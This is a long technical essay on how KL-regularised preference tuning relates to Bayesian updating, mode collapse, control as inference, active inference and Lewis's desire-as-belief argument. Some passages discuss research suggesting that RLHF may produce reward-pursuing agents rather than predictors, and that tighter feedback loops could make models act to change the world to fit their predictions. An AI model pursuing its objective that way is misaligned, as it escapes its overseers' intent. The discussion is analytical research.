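This is a correct Bayesian update about texts. Whether it is also a sound update about the world depends on where the reward comes from. Suppose the two answers are diagnoses, and a laboratory test comes back positive, as it does for 20% of patients with the first illness and 80% of patients with the second. If the rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the probability of the second diagnosis rises from 30% to 63%, which is what a doctor should believe after seeing the test.

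Now suppose there is no test, but raters find the second diagnosis reassuring and reward it by the same margin, about 1.39. The same arithmetic again raises the second diagnosis's probability to 63%, but such patients still have the second illness only 30% of the time. The 63% is correct only as an estimate of how often the second diagnosis would appear in texts filtered by raters' approval.

The reward therefore has to be the log-likelihood of real evidence about the question, up to an additive constant, and it has to have the right scale relative to $\beta$. With the test's log-likelihoods as rewards, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise the likelihoods to the tenth power, as if ten independent tests had come back positive. The probability of the second diagnosis would then exceed 99.99%.

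The evidence must also be new. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a grader with no further information rewards each answer with the logarithm of its probability. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer rises from 70% to 84%, because the update counts the same information twice.

Rewards from an answer key are a harder case. On a training question, the key is evidence of which answer is correct, so moving probability to that answer is sound. But the model has no key for a new question. If it can't distinguish the new questions where the leading answer is wrong, it has the same problem as in the second example, where a high average reward for the leading answer pushed that answer's probability far above its accuracy.

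Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading mainly to separate choosing the distribution a model should have from finding a model close to it. They don't claim that the posterior is a belief about facts, and the reading helps separate these tasks even when the "evidence" is only that people liked a reply.

### Separating the forecast from the reward

Suppose someone has only the trained model, which gives the second answer 54%. Many histories could have produced this number. Here are three, all with $\beta = 1$:

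| Second answer before training | Its reward minus the first answer's | Second answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 54% |
| 54% | 0 | 54% |
| 90% | −2.04 | 54% |

The same is true for any starting distribution $\rho$ that gives every reply a positive probability. If the reward is $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\rho(y))$, then $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi^*(y)$, so training from $\rho$ with this reward has the same optimum. The trained probabilities therefore can't be split into a forecast and a preference without further information. A network might still produce its old forecast in response to a different prompt, such as a request to predict what most people would write, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

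If the developer has kept the starting model, the split becomes possible. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

In the first example, the log ratios are −0.42 for the first answer and 0.58 for the second. They differ by 1, which is the difference in reward. The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between replies. DPO relies on this relation. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. Someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can therefore recover the rewards only up to scale.

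The preference-tuned model should also be compared with the model that preference tuning started from, which is often an instruction-tuned model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In that case, a comparison with the base model would mix the effects of the reward with those of instruction tuning.

For agents that act over several steps, the log ratios may not recover the total reward exactly, even with the right reference. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that this happens when the environment responds at random. The formula includes terms for how much better or worse each new situation is than expected, and these cancel only when the environment is predictable.

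Another option is to leave the starting model unchanged. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the prior and trains a second, smaller network to predict future reward. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, dropping weak ones and copying promising ones. As the number of attempts grows, the results approach a sample from $\pi^*$, provided the reward predictions are accurate. The method did better than prompting alone on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, and with enough computation at the time of use, it also outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning. The forecast and the preference stay in separate networks and combine only in the selection of attempts.

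### From forecast to choice

When a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, that number estimates how often the answer follows the prompt. After preference fine-tuning, the reward depends on which reply the model produces, so the optimal probability of a reply is how often the model should choose it. In the second example, choosing the first answer 99% of the time is a good policy because it makes the model right almost 70% of the time. Drawing answers at 70% and 30% would make it right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Similarly, a doctor who thinks one of two illnesses is 70% likely doesn't treat three in ten such patients for the other.

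Preference fine-tuning can make a model's answers more accurate while making the probabilities it assigns to them worse as forecasts. Korbak and colleagues draw the same contrast between a policy, which should choose the best action, and a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, suggests that developers may need to give feedback on a whole distribution of responses rather than on single ones, because the training objective doesn't explicitly reward calibration. However, a reply can also include a stated confidence. A model could write "probably the first, about 70%" in 99% of its replies, and a developer could reward the stated number with a proper scoring rule. The forecast would then be the 70% in the text, and the 99% would still be the probability of choosing that reply.

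Measurements of token probabilities fit this account. Li and colleagues found that when RLHF models continue their own text, their most probable next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. If a model is likely to produce only a few different texts, its next token should usually be easy to predict. But these probabilities depend on wording as well as answers, so they can't show how overconfident the models are about facts.

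The formula also does not specify what kind of system produces the probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) asks whether RLHF yields a predictor of a particular kind of text, such as the replies of a helpful person, or an agent that pursues reward. It calls the first possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and considers it plausible but uncertain. Both kinds of system could produce the same $\pi^*$ on the training prompts and then behave differently on others. Developers could look for a safer condition for a predictor, but an agent might keep pursuing its objective under any condition.

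### Language models as atypical active inference agents

Kulveit and colleagues treat each token a model writes for a user as a very small action. These actions can affect the world when people publish the text on web pages or carry out plans it contains, when other software takes it as input, and when readers pick up ideas from it. Some of the consequences appear in the text that developers use to train later models.

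The models are atypical because they lack a fast feedback loop. In 2023, developers trained a new generation only about once a year, while an animal sees the effects of its movements almost at once. Within a conversation, the problem is instead that a model's output becomes part of its input, and the model doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

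Kulveit and colleagues count RLHF as a minimal closed loop, because what the model writes during training affects its reward. The loop would be tighter if developers fine-tuned each model on its conversations with users, and tighter still if the model learned continuously from users' responses. Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter loops would make models more agentic, and that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions.

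The derivation of $\pi^*$ supports only part of the account given by Kulveit and colleagues. It confirms that one distribution can govern both prediction and action, and that feedback on the action changes the prediction. But in their account the pressure to change the world comes from prediction error alone, whereas in RLHF it comes from a reward that developers add. So a model becoming more goal-directed through RLHF is weak evidence that prediction error would have the same effect. The feedback loop in RLHF is also narrow, because it contains the reply and the rater's reaction but usually not the later event that would show whether the reply was true.

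### Loss of diversity

A small $\beta$ can turn 70% into 99%, and it can also remove most of the variety from a model's replies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate how strong this effect is in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Suppose the starting model gives two replies the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as commonly used, the optimum makes the higher-reward reply more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

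*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps a nonzero probability. That result and the one above are both correct, because a reply with a probability of $10^{-43}$ still has a nonzero probability, even though no one will ever see the model produce it.

Giving correct answers equal rewards doesn't restore variety either. If the starting model writes one correct answer 15 times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio at 15 to 1 for every $\beta$. Preserving the ratio is good for a forecast, but it is a problem for a developer who wants the model to explore unusual solutions.

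GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. The formula implies that 1 should stay ahead, but unless the base model almost never wrote 2, the optimal policy would still produce both numbers.

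*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that could account for the excess. Training minimizes $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which heavily penalizes a model for producing what the target makes improbable but does little to stop it from omitting some of what the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target instead, because a sufficiently flexible model can match it whichever direction of the divergence is minimized. The two explanations are compatible, since the target can be narrow and training can produce a distribution that is narrower still.

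Dymetman uses a toy example to show how this can happen. There are five possible outputs. A checker accepts three of them, which have probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18% under the base model. Keeping only the accepted outputs and rescaling gives the ideal distribution of 20%, 44% and 36%, which $\pi^*$ approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose the model can't represent this distribution exactly and must use one of two approximations. The first nearly keeps these proportions and produces an accepted output 93% of the time. The second produces an accepted output 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For a small enough $\beta$, the second scores higher, although it is much further from the ideal distribution.

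To restore variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good replies that the starting model finds improbable, just enough to make all good replies equally probable at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced a model that gave the two numbers about equally often. But this method would also distort a forecast. If two acceptable answers had probabilities of 70% and 30%, its target would be 50% each, regardless of the evidence for them.

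The loss of variety is also much less clear in their test on open-ended questions, which counts the distinct kinds of answer a model gives. The untrained model averaged 4.01. Two standard training methods lowered this to 3.96 and 3.88, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so the difference could be chance. The two versions of their own method averaged 4.14 and 4.62.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

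In practice, developers only approximate $\pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, as one approximate optimizer with several components, including fitting the reward model and sampling replies. Errors in the reward matter more when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that overrates one reply by 0.1 multiplies that reply's odds by 2.7, even at the optimum.

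Korbak and colleagues also mention a regularity their account doesn't explain. In experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, the average reward rose roughly with the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The Bayesian reading describes where training should end but explains little about how the model gets there, and developers may stop training well before that point.

A stronger penalty may also preserve less of the old forecast than its size suggests. *ARMOR* (2026) measures the KL divergence in both directions as $\beta$ increases. The divergence that the penalty targets, $D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, shrinks drastically, but $D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ shrinks much more slowly. The second divergence is the new model's extra surprisal on text from the old one, so it is a better measure of lost forecasting ability. A developer who monitors only the penalty could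 therefore miss much of the loss.

Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert recounts in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the first RLHF work on language models adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. Later recipes mostly use a small fixed $\beta$ or none. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 don't include one. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero.

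Without the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer applies, and the optimum in the second worked example gives the first answer a probability of 100%. How much of the old forecast remains then depends on the training algorithm and when training stops. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model, because it learns from the model's own outputs. This tendency could preserve much of the model's knowledge on unrelated questions, but it doesn't hold an answer at 70% when choosing that answer every time gets a higher reward.

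## Why assuming success makes predictions optimistic

A language model writes every word of its own reply, so training can set a reply's probability according to its reward. But the outcomes of most actions also depend on events that the agent doesn't control. If an agent assumes that it has succeeded and works out what must have happened, it will infer that it acted well, but also that it was lucky. Control as inference, a machine learning method, plans this way. Its mathematics shows how the optimism arises and how to remove it.

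### Turning a decision into an inference

A conventional planner uses a model of the world to find the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) instead treats the actions as unknowns to infer. His model starts with the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and an action prior, which usually makes every action equally likely.

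Levine then adds a yes-or-no variable for each step, the same one that Korbak and colleagues use in their account of RLHF. Levine calls it optimality, but "success" is a plainer name. An action $a$ in state $s$ with reward $r(s,a)$ counts as a success with probability

$$p(\text{success} \mid s,a) = e^{r(s,a)}.$$

As in their account, subtracting a constant keeps every reward at or below zero without changing the result.

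The agent then assumes success at every step and applies Bayes' theorem. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. Then

$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}.$$

This is the formula for $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$ and trajectories in place of replies. To choose an action, the agent works out how common each action is among successful trajectories.

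The method works well if every action has one certain result, because assuming success then changes only the probabilities of the actions, not what they lead to. Levine shows that the resulting policy maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the actions, so it varies its actions when their rewards are similar. When chance affects the results, the same calculation also changes the agent's beliefs about how likely each result is.

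### A gamble

Suppose an agent can choose a safe act that gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the safe act is better.

Subtracting 5 from every payoff gives −4 for the safe act, 0 for a win and −5 for a loss. The probabilities of success are then 1.8%, 100% and 0.67%. Now imagine 10,000 trials in which the agent picks an act by tossing a coin, and an observer keeps the record of each trial with its probability of success:

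| Trial | Number | Chance of keeping the record | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 5,000 | 1.8% | 92 |
| Gamble, won | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Gamble, lost | 4,500 | 0.67% | 30 |

Of the 622 records, 530 (85%) are gambles, and 500 of those gambles (94%) are wins. Exact inference, which applies Bayes' theorem without further restrictions, gives the same percentages: the agent should gamble 85% of the time, and the chance of a win given a gamble and success is 94%.

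Both numbers describe the kept records correctly, but it is a mistake to use them for a decision the agent hasn't made yet, when the chance of winning is still 10%. An agent that gambled 85% of the time would earn 0.57 on average, less than the 0.75 it would earn by choosing with a coin toss.

For longer tasks, Levine computes the score $Q$ of each action by working backward from the end. Let $V(s')$ be the log probability of success from the next state $s'$ onward. Exact inference gives

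$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s')}\bigr].$$

In the original payoffs, the gamble scores $\log(0.1\,e^5 + 0.9) \approx 2.76$ and the safe act scores 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcome, even an unlikely one. If the payoff for losing were −100 instead of 0, the gamble's expected value would drop to −89.5, but its score would drop only to 2.70. Levine warns that such a policy may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

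The agent's belief about what happens next changes in a matching way:

$$p(s' \mid s,a,\text{success}) = p(s' \mid s,a)\, \frac{e^{V(s')}}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s')}\bigr]}.$$

Assuming success raises the probability of promising outcomes, as fine-tuning does for high-reward replies. But when an agent assigns a higher probability to a good dice roll or a favorable decision by a stranger, neither becomes more likely to happen.

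Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can partly control the dynamics, with a penalty that grows as they depart from the true ones. The gamble's score fits this description exactly. If the agent could raise its chance of winning to 94%, the gamble would pay 4.71 on average. The penalty is the KL divergence between the 94% belief and the true 10%, which is 1.96 (with natural logarithms). Subtracting it from 4.71 gives the gamble's score of about 2.76.

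### Letting only the actions change

Levine's repair is to fix the dynamics and the starting state at their true probabilities, so that only the policy $\pi$ can vary:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is an example of structured variational inference. Variational inference approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family, and "structured" means that the family keeps certain relationships between the variables. Here, every member of the family has the true dynamics. When Levine compares $q$ with the distribution that assumes success, the terms for the dynamics cancel, which leaves expected reward plus the entropy of the actions. The score becomes

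$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

an ordinary average over what might happen. The gamble now scores 0.5 and the safe act 1. The policy makes each act's probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so the agent gambles 38% of the time. It does so because the entropy term rewards variety, while its belief about the odds stays at 10%.

Larger rewards make the entropy term matter less. They improve the repaired policy but make exact inference worse:

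| All payoffs multiplied by | Chance of winning, given a gamble and success | How often exact inference gambles | How often the repaired policy gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 94% | 85% | 38% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 27% |

The true chance of winning is 10% in every row, and the safe act always pays twice the gamble's average.

In exact inference, the agent's act and the result of the gamble are both unknown quantities, and Bayes' theorem revises both. The success variable doesn't specify that the agent chooses only the act, so someone has to add that information to make the repair. Levine concedes that holding the dynamics fixed is a slightly unsatisfying departure from plain inference, but shows that it amounts to a standard approximation. The approximation leads to better decisions than the exact answer because it separates what the agent can choose from what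 it can only predict.

The same distinction matters for a language model in conversation. If developers reweighted whole conversations by reward, including the user's messages, the formula would raise the probability of grateful user messages as well as helpful replies. Changing only the probabilities of the model's own words would avoid this.

### Where active inference puts value

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods in a common notation. Both start from a model of the world that contains no values, but they add values in different places. Control as inference adds the success variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the likelihood, which is the probability of each observation in each state. Active inference replaces the prior over observations with one that favors rewarding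 observations, without adding a variable.

Millidge and colleagues think active inference thereby contaminates a truthful model and gives up some of its flexibility. They illustrate this with a variant that puts the values in the likelihood. When the agent sees its state directly, this variant is mathematically the same as control as inference. But a likelihood that holds values can no longer describe the agent's senses. For example, a single table can't record both how often a thermometer reads 37°C when a patient has a fever and how much a doctor wants to see that reading.

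Whether an active inference agent would take the gamble depends on which distribution it uses to average over outcomes. Expected free energy is averaged over the agent's forecast for each plan. If the preference for each payoff is proportional to $e$ raised to that payoff, the preference distribution gives the payoff of 5 a probability of about 98%, which is even more optimistic than the 94% from exact inference. The forecast of winning the gamble stays at 10%. If each outcome fully reveals the hidden state, ambiguity is zero and the plans differ only in risk. The risk is 4.20 for the gamble and 4.02 for the safe act, so the agent chooses the safe act.

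This agent can still choose differently from one that maximizes expected reward. If the chance of winning rose to 15%, the gamble would be worth 0.75 on average, still less than the safe act. But the gamble would have the lower risk, because the KL divergence also falls as outcomes become more varied. The agent would gamble while knowing the odds, so its choice would reflect an unusual preference, not a false belief.

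Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as biased perception, with a model that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled." *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) refers to an optimism bias that makes preferred sensations more likely in the agent's model. These descriptions fit the preference distribution and the optimistic priors of the mountain car. They don't fit the forecasts of an agent that plans by expected free energy if its inference about the world is accurate, as Millidge and colleagues assume in deriving the score. They also note that control as inference needs an explicit assumption that beliefs about states follow the true dynamics, for the reason Levine gives. Both methods therefore depend on a forecast that isn't affected by the agent's preferences.

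Where each framework puts values also affects how its agents explore. The active inference score rewards information gain, while control as inference only encourages random variation in the agent's actions.

### How preferences change what an agent learns

Even when an agent stores its preferences separately from its beliefs, they can affect those beliefs by determining what it experiences. Torresan and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in a three-by-three grid. Each agent had four moves to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It always knew where it was, but it had to learn where each move would take it. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

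The researchers gave each agent one of four kinds of preference. A "hard" preference put nearly all its probability on one square, while a "soft" one spread some over nearby squares. Two of the four kinds also included intermediate goals, with a different preferred square at each step. Ten agents had each kind of preference, and each agent played 200 episodes.

| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the 8th on |
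| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the 17th episode |
| Hard or soft, final goal only | A sharp drop in success around the 50th episode, then at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes |

The agents with intermediate goals settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this. If so, the more detailed preferences improved the agents' performance but left them with a poorer model of the world.

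The agents with only a final goal failed because they sometimes rated plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. This happened because they hadn't tried the failing plans often enough to learn where those plans led. The KL divergence from a sharp preference is large when an agent confidently predicts that it will end up somewhere else, but smaller when its prediction is very uncertain.

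Suppose the preference puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares. A familiar route spends three steps on squares the agent knows are not the goal, each with a risk of 4.61, and its last step on the goal, with a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. An untried plan that seems equally likely to lead to any square has a risk of only 1.91 per step, for a total of 7.6. With intermediate goals, the familiar route matches the preference at every step, and its total drops to 0.3.

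The agent favors a plan that it has no reason to think will work. This looks like optimism, but the agent's forecast for the plan is vague rather than favorable. Trying the plan also partly corrects the error, because the agent learns where the plan leads. The agents still reached the goal most of the time because they added up the probabilities of all plans that began with the same move, instead of following the single most probable plan.

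In a small grid, researchers can compare everything an agent has learned with the truth, which they couldn't do with an animal. This makes small grids good for finding mechanisms like this one. But the experiment can't show how large the effects would be in a world with millions of states, where an agent could never try every route. Each move in this grid also has only one possible result, so the experiment can't test the kind of optimism Levine describes, which arises only when results depend on chance.

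*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes a simulation with several food sources in which active inference agents also kept to a small area, mostly near one source, where they could expect both food and information. Agents with no preferences, designed only to occupy as many future paths of states and actions as possible, moved between sources depending on their energy and beliefs. The active inference agents' spot was good by their own score, but staying there would give them little experience of the other sources.

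### Optimism as a built-in belief

*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy, 2025) builds optimism directly into agents' beliefs to study its effects. The agents all have the same preferences but differ in how likely they think good outcomes are. The researchers distinguish this optimism from what they call the generic optimism of active inference, in which an agent selects a plan believing that the plan will fulfil its preferences.

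In one task, an agent could win or lose $4 on one slot machine arm, win or lose $1 on another, or stay out. Over 60 trials, the agent with an optimism level of 0.7 earned the most, mainly by staying with the $4 arm. The agent at 0.1 tried both arms, had some losses and stopped playing with a net loss. The most optimistic agents earned less than the one at 0.7.

The result depends on the odds. The $4 arm was profitable in this task, so the agent made money when its belief encouraged it to keep playing. By contrast, Fisher and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps expecting to catch fish in a river where pollution has killed them all. They haven't fitted the model to human data. In another simulation, of how people respond to good and bad news, they searched for bias strengths that reproduced earlier findings, so the resemblance to real people is weak evidence for the model.

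Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, argue that any agent that continues to exist must believe that the world offers it opportunities. They accept that such an agent may hold many false beliefs, but think that reality limits these beliefs. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup of coffee will keep getting prediction errors if there is no coffee in the house. They add that an agent whose actions regularly succeed must have a model that resembles the world to some degree, since its success would otherwise be a miracle.

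This argument works for false beliefs that the agent tests. The pessimistic agent at the slot machine stopped playing, so it got no more evidence that could correct its belief. The argument is harder to apply to exact inference, because the agent in the gamble already knows that the chance of winning is 10%. A thousand more gambles would not make its model of the odds more accurate, and assuming success would still turn the 10% into 94%.

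An agent may also prefer a belief for its own sake. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model people who want to believe something because it is comforting or because their friends believe it. The agent weighs how much it likes a belief, how well the belief explains the evidence, and how far it is from what the agent believed before. In the simplest case, the best compromise is

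$$q(s) \propto p(s)\; p(o \mid s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{u(s)/\lambda},$$

where $p(s)$ is the prior, $o$ is the evidence and $u(s)$ is how much the agent likes believing $s$. The number $\alpha$ is the weight on explaining the evidence, and $\lambda$ is the cost of changing one's mind. The agent follows Bayes' theorem if $u$ is zero and $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$.

Hyland and Albarracin simulate a coin that the agent initially thinks has a 30% chance of landing heads. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, and the agent prefers believing in heads by 1 unit. Evidence that favors neither side then raises its belief in heads to 54%, the same change that a reward of 1 produced in the fine-tuning example. If the evidence is four times as likely under tails, a Bayesian would lower the probability of heads to 10%, but this agent lowers it only to 23%.

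The simulations also included two agents that started with the same belief and saw the same evidence, but wanted to believe opposite things. When $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ were low, their beliefs ended up far apart. Raising either number brought their beliefs closer together, but a high $\lambda$ did so only because it kept both agents close to their original belief, even when the evidence was strong.

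## Lewis's proof against desire as belief

Hyland and Albarracin's agents distort their beliefs because they like believing some things more than others. Philosophers have debated a proposal that looks safer, in which beliefs follow the evidence and desires follow beliefs. A rational agent would want something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. The strength of a desire would then be an ordinary probability, and one accurate distribution could hold everything the agent believes and wants. David Lewis argued in *Desire as belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996) that no rational agent who learns from evidence can work this way.

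Lewis starts with a philosophy department that must hire either Neiss, who is friendly and fair-minded, or Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. An old friend of Neiss votes for Meane, believing that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that this belief alone moved the voter. Lewis, a Humean, replies that the voter also wanted to hire the best candidate, though this desire was "cold" and brought no pleasure. The formal argument is about whether such a desire could come automatically with the belief.

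### Desirability as an average

Lewis uses the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which gives each proposition $A$ a probability $P(A)$ and a desirability $V(A)$. According to *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016), the standard interpretation of desirability is news value, or how welcome it would be to learn that $A$ is true. Most propositions can come true in several ways, so Jeffrey averages over them. If exactly one of the possibilities $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ is true, then

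$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, V(A \,\&\, S_i).$$

Suppose a friend's visit is worth 10 if it lasts a week and 4 if it lasts one night. Someone who thinks there is a one-third chance that a visit would last a week gives the news of a visit a desirability of 6. Because desirability is an average, it can't be higher than the value of the best case or lower than the value of the worst.

### From the thesis to a contradiction

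Write $A^\circ$ for the proposition that $A$ is good, and suppose desirability runs from 0 to 1. The thesis that Lewis attacks, Desire as Belief, is

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ).$$

The proof also needs the assumption that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable $A$ is, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance. Jeffrey's formula seems to support this, because its weights are already probabilities given $A$.

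Let $V_A$ and $P_A$ be the agent's desirabilities and probabilities after learning $A$. A rational agent should satisfy the thesis both before and after. Applying the thesis, then Invariance, then the thesis again and finally Bayesian updating gives

$$P(A^\circ) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(A^\circ) = P(A^\circ \mid A).$$

So $A$ and $A^\circ$ must be independent. As Piller (2000) puts it in *Doing What Is Best*, nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. This is already hard to believe. In Piller's example, John joins a party only when he is in a good mood, and his good mood makes the party a success, so his arrival is evidence that his coming was good.

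An agent who starts out with this independence will also lose it after learning certain things. Let $A$ be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and suppose the four combinations of $A$ and $A^\circ$ each have a probability of 25%. A reliable colleague then reveals that the department has hired Meane, or that hiring Meane would be good, or both. This rules out one combination, and the other three keep their relative sizes:

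| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and hiring Meane is good | 25% | 33% |
| Hired, and hiring Meane is not good | 25% | 33% |
| Not hired, but hiring Meane would be good | 25% | 33% |
| Not hired, and hiring Meane would not be good | 25% | 0% |
| **Probability that hiring Meane is good** | **50%** | **67%** |
| **The same, given that the department hired Meane** | **50%** | **50%** |

The thesis now requires a desirability of 0.67. But the desirability of hiring Meane is an average over the first two rows, which are still equally likely. If the value of each row hasn't changed, the desirability is still 0.5. The agent must give up either the thesis or Bayesian updating, and Lewis gives up the thesis.

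*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) points out that weakening the thesis to an approximate match doesn't help, because the gap can be large. For instance, if $A$ and $A^\circ$ are independent and each has a probability of 1%, learning that at least one is true raises the probability of $A^\circ$ to about 50%, but its probability given $A$ stays at 1%. The proof needs all four combinations of truth values for $A$ and $A^\circ$ to be possible at the start, but *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) remarks that if the thesis holds only when one of these combinations is impossible, it has already failed.

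Lewis's 1988 proof is more complicated and allows for evidence that falls short of certainty. According to Piller, it implies that no evidence could change both how likely an agent thinks $A$ is and how much the agent wants $A$. Lewis gives a counterexample from *The Pirates of Penzance*, in which Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan. When Frederic discovers that this is a lie, he thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley. Being moralistic, he also wants this more than he did before, because he thinks Stanley deserves it.

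### Whether learning changes a desire

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. Jeffrey gives a tautology, a proposition true in every possible case, a constant desirability, usually zero, because it is never news. Once someone is certain of $B$, it is no longer news either, so its desirability must also be zero. Suppose surviving the day is worth 1 and dying is worth 0. To someone with a 50% chance of surviving, the news of survival is worth 0.5 more than expected. At 99%, it is worth only 0.01 more, while the news of impending death is 0.99 worse than expected. At 100%, the news of survival is worth no more than expected, so its desirability is zero.

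With this scale, the step $V(A) = V_A(A)$ in Lewis's chain of equations fails. But the thesis then has the odd consequence that when the person becomes certain of surviving, their degree of belief that survival is good must change to match the tautology's desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this because they take such numbers to be measured from a zero point that moves. The person's ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay the same throughout. This makes the thesis consistent, but $A^\circ$ can no longer be read as a fixed fact about whether survival is good.

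Decision theorists also dispute Invariance. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, but notes that Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both accept a thesis that implies it. The disagreement is partly about where to set zero on the scale of value. If we measure every outcome on a fixed scale, as in the hiring example, learning that $A$ is true doesn't change its value, and the proof works.

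Lewis also argued separately for Invariance. A fully specified possible world includes the facts about what is good in it, so an agent evaluating it doesn't need to consult their own opinion about what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a world would also have to specify whether it is good that this very world is actual. They see no reason why an anti-Humean must accept propositions that specify their own goodness.

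*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) keeps both the thesis and Invariance by separating facts from values. Each possible world has a factual part and an evaluative part, and its probability is the product of the two parts' probabilities. Learning a purely factual proposition then never changes the probability of a purely evaluative one, so $A$ and $A^\circ$ stay independent. The colleague's news about Meane mixes fact and value, so the construction excludes it as evidence.

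This shows that the thesis can be consistent if factual evidence doesn't affect judgments of value. John's arrival, for example, could not be evidence that it is good that he came. Bradley and List don't claim that one can always separate facts and values this way. Where facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up Invariance, since it is unsurprising that people change their evaluation of something after learning that it is true.

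### Causes instead of evidence

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could switch to causal decision theory. Jeffrey's theory weights outcomes by their probability given that $A$ is true, while causal decision theory weights them by how likely they would be if $A$ were true. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else must have, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Learning that $A$ is true can change the causal weights, so Lewis's argument for Invariance no longer works.

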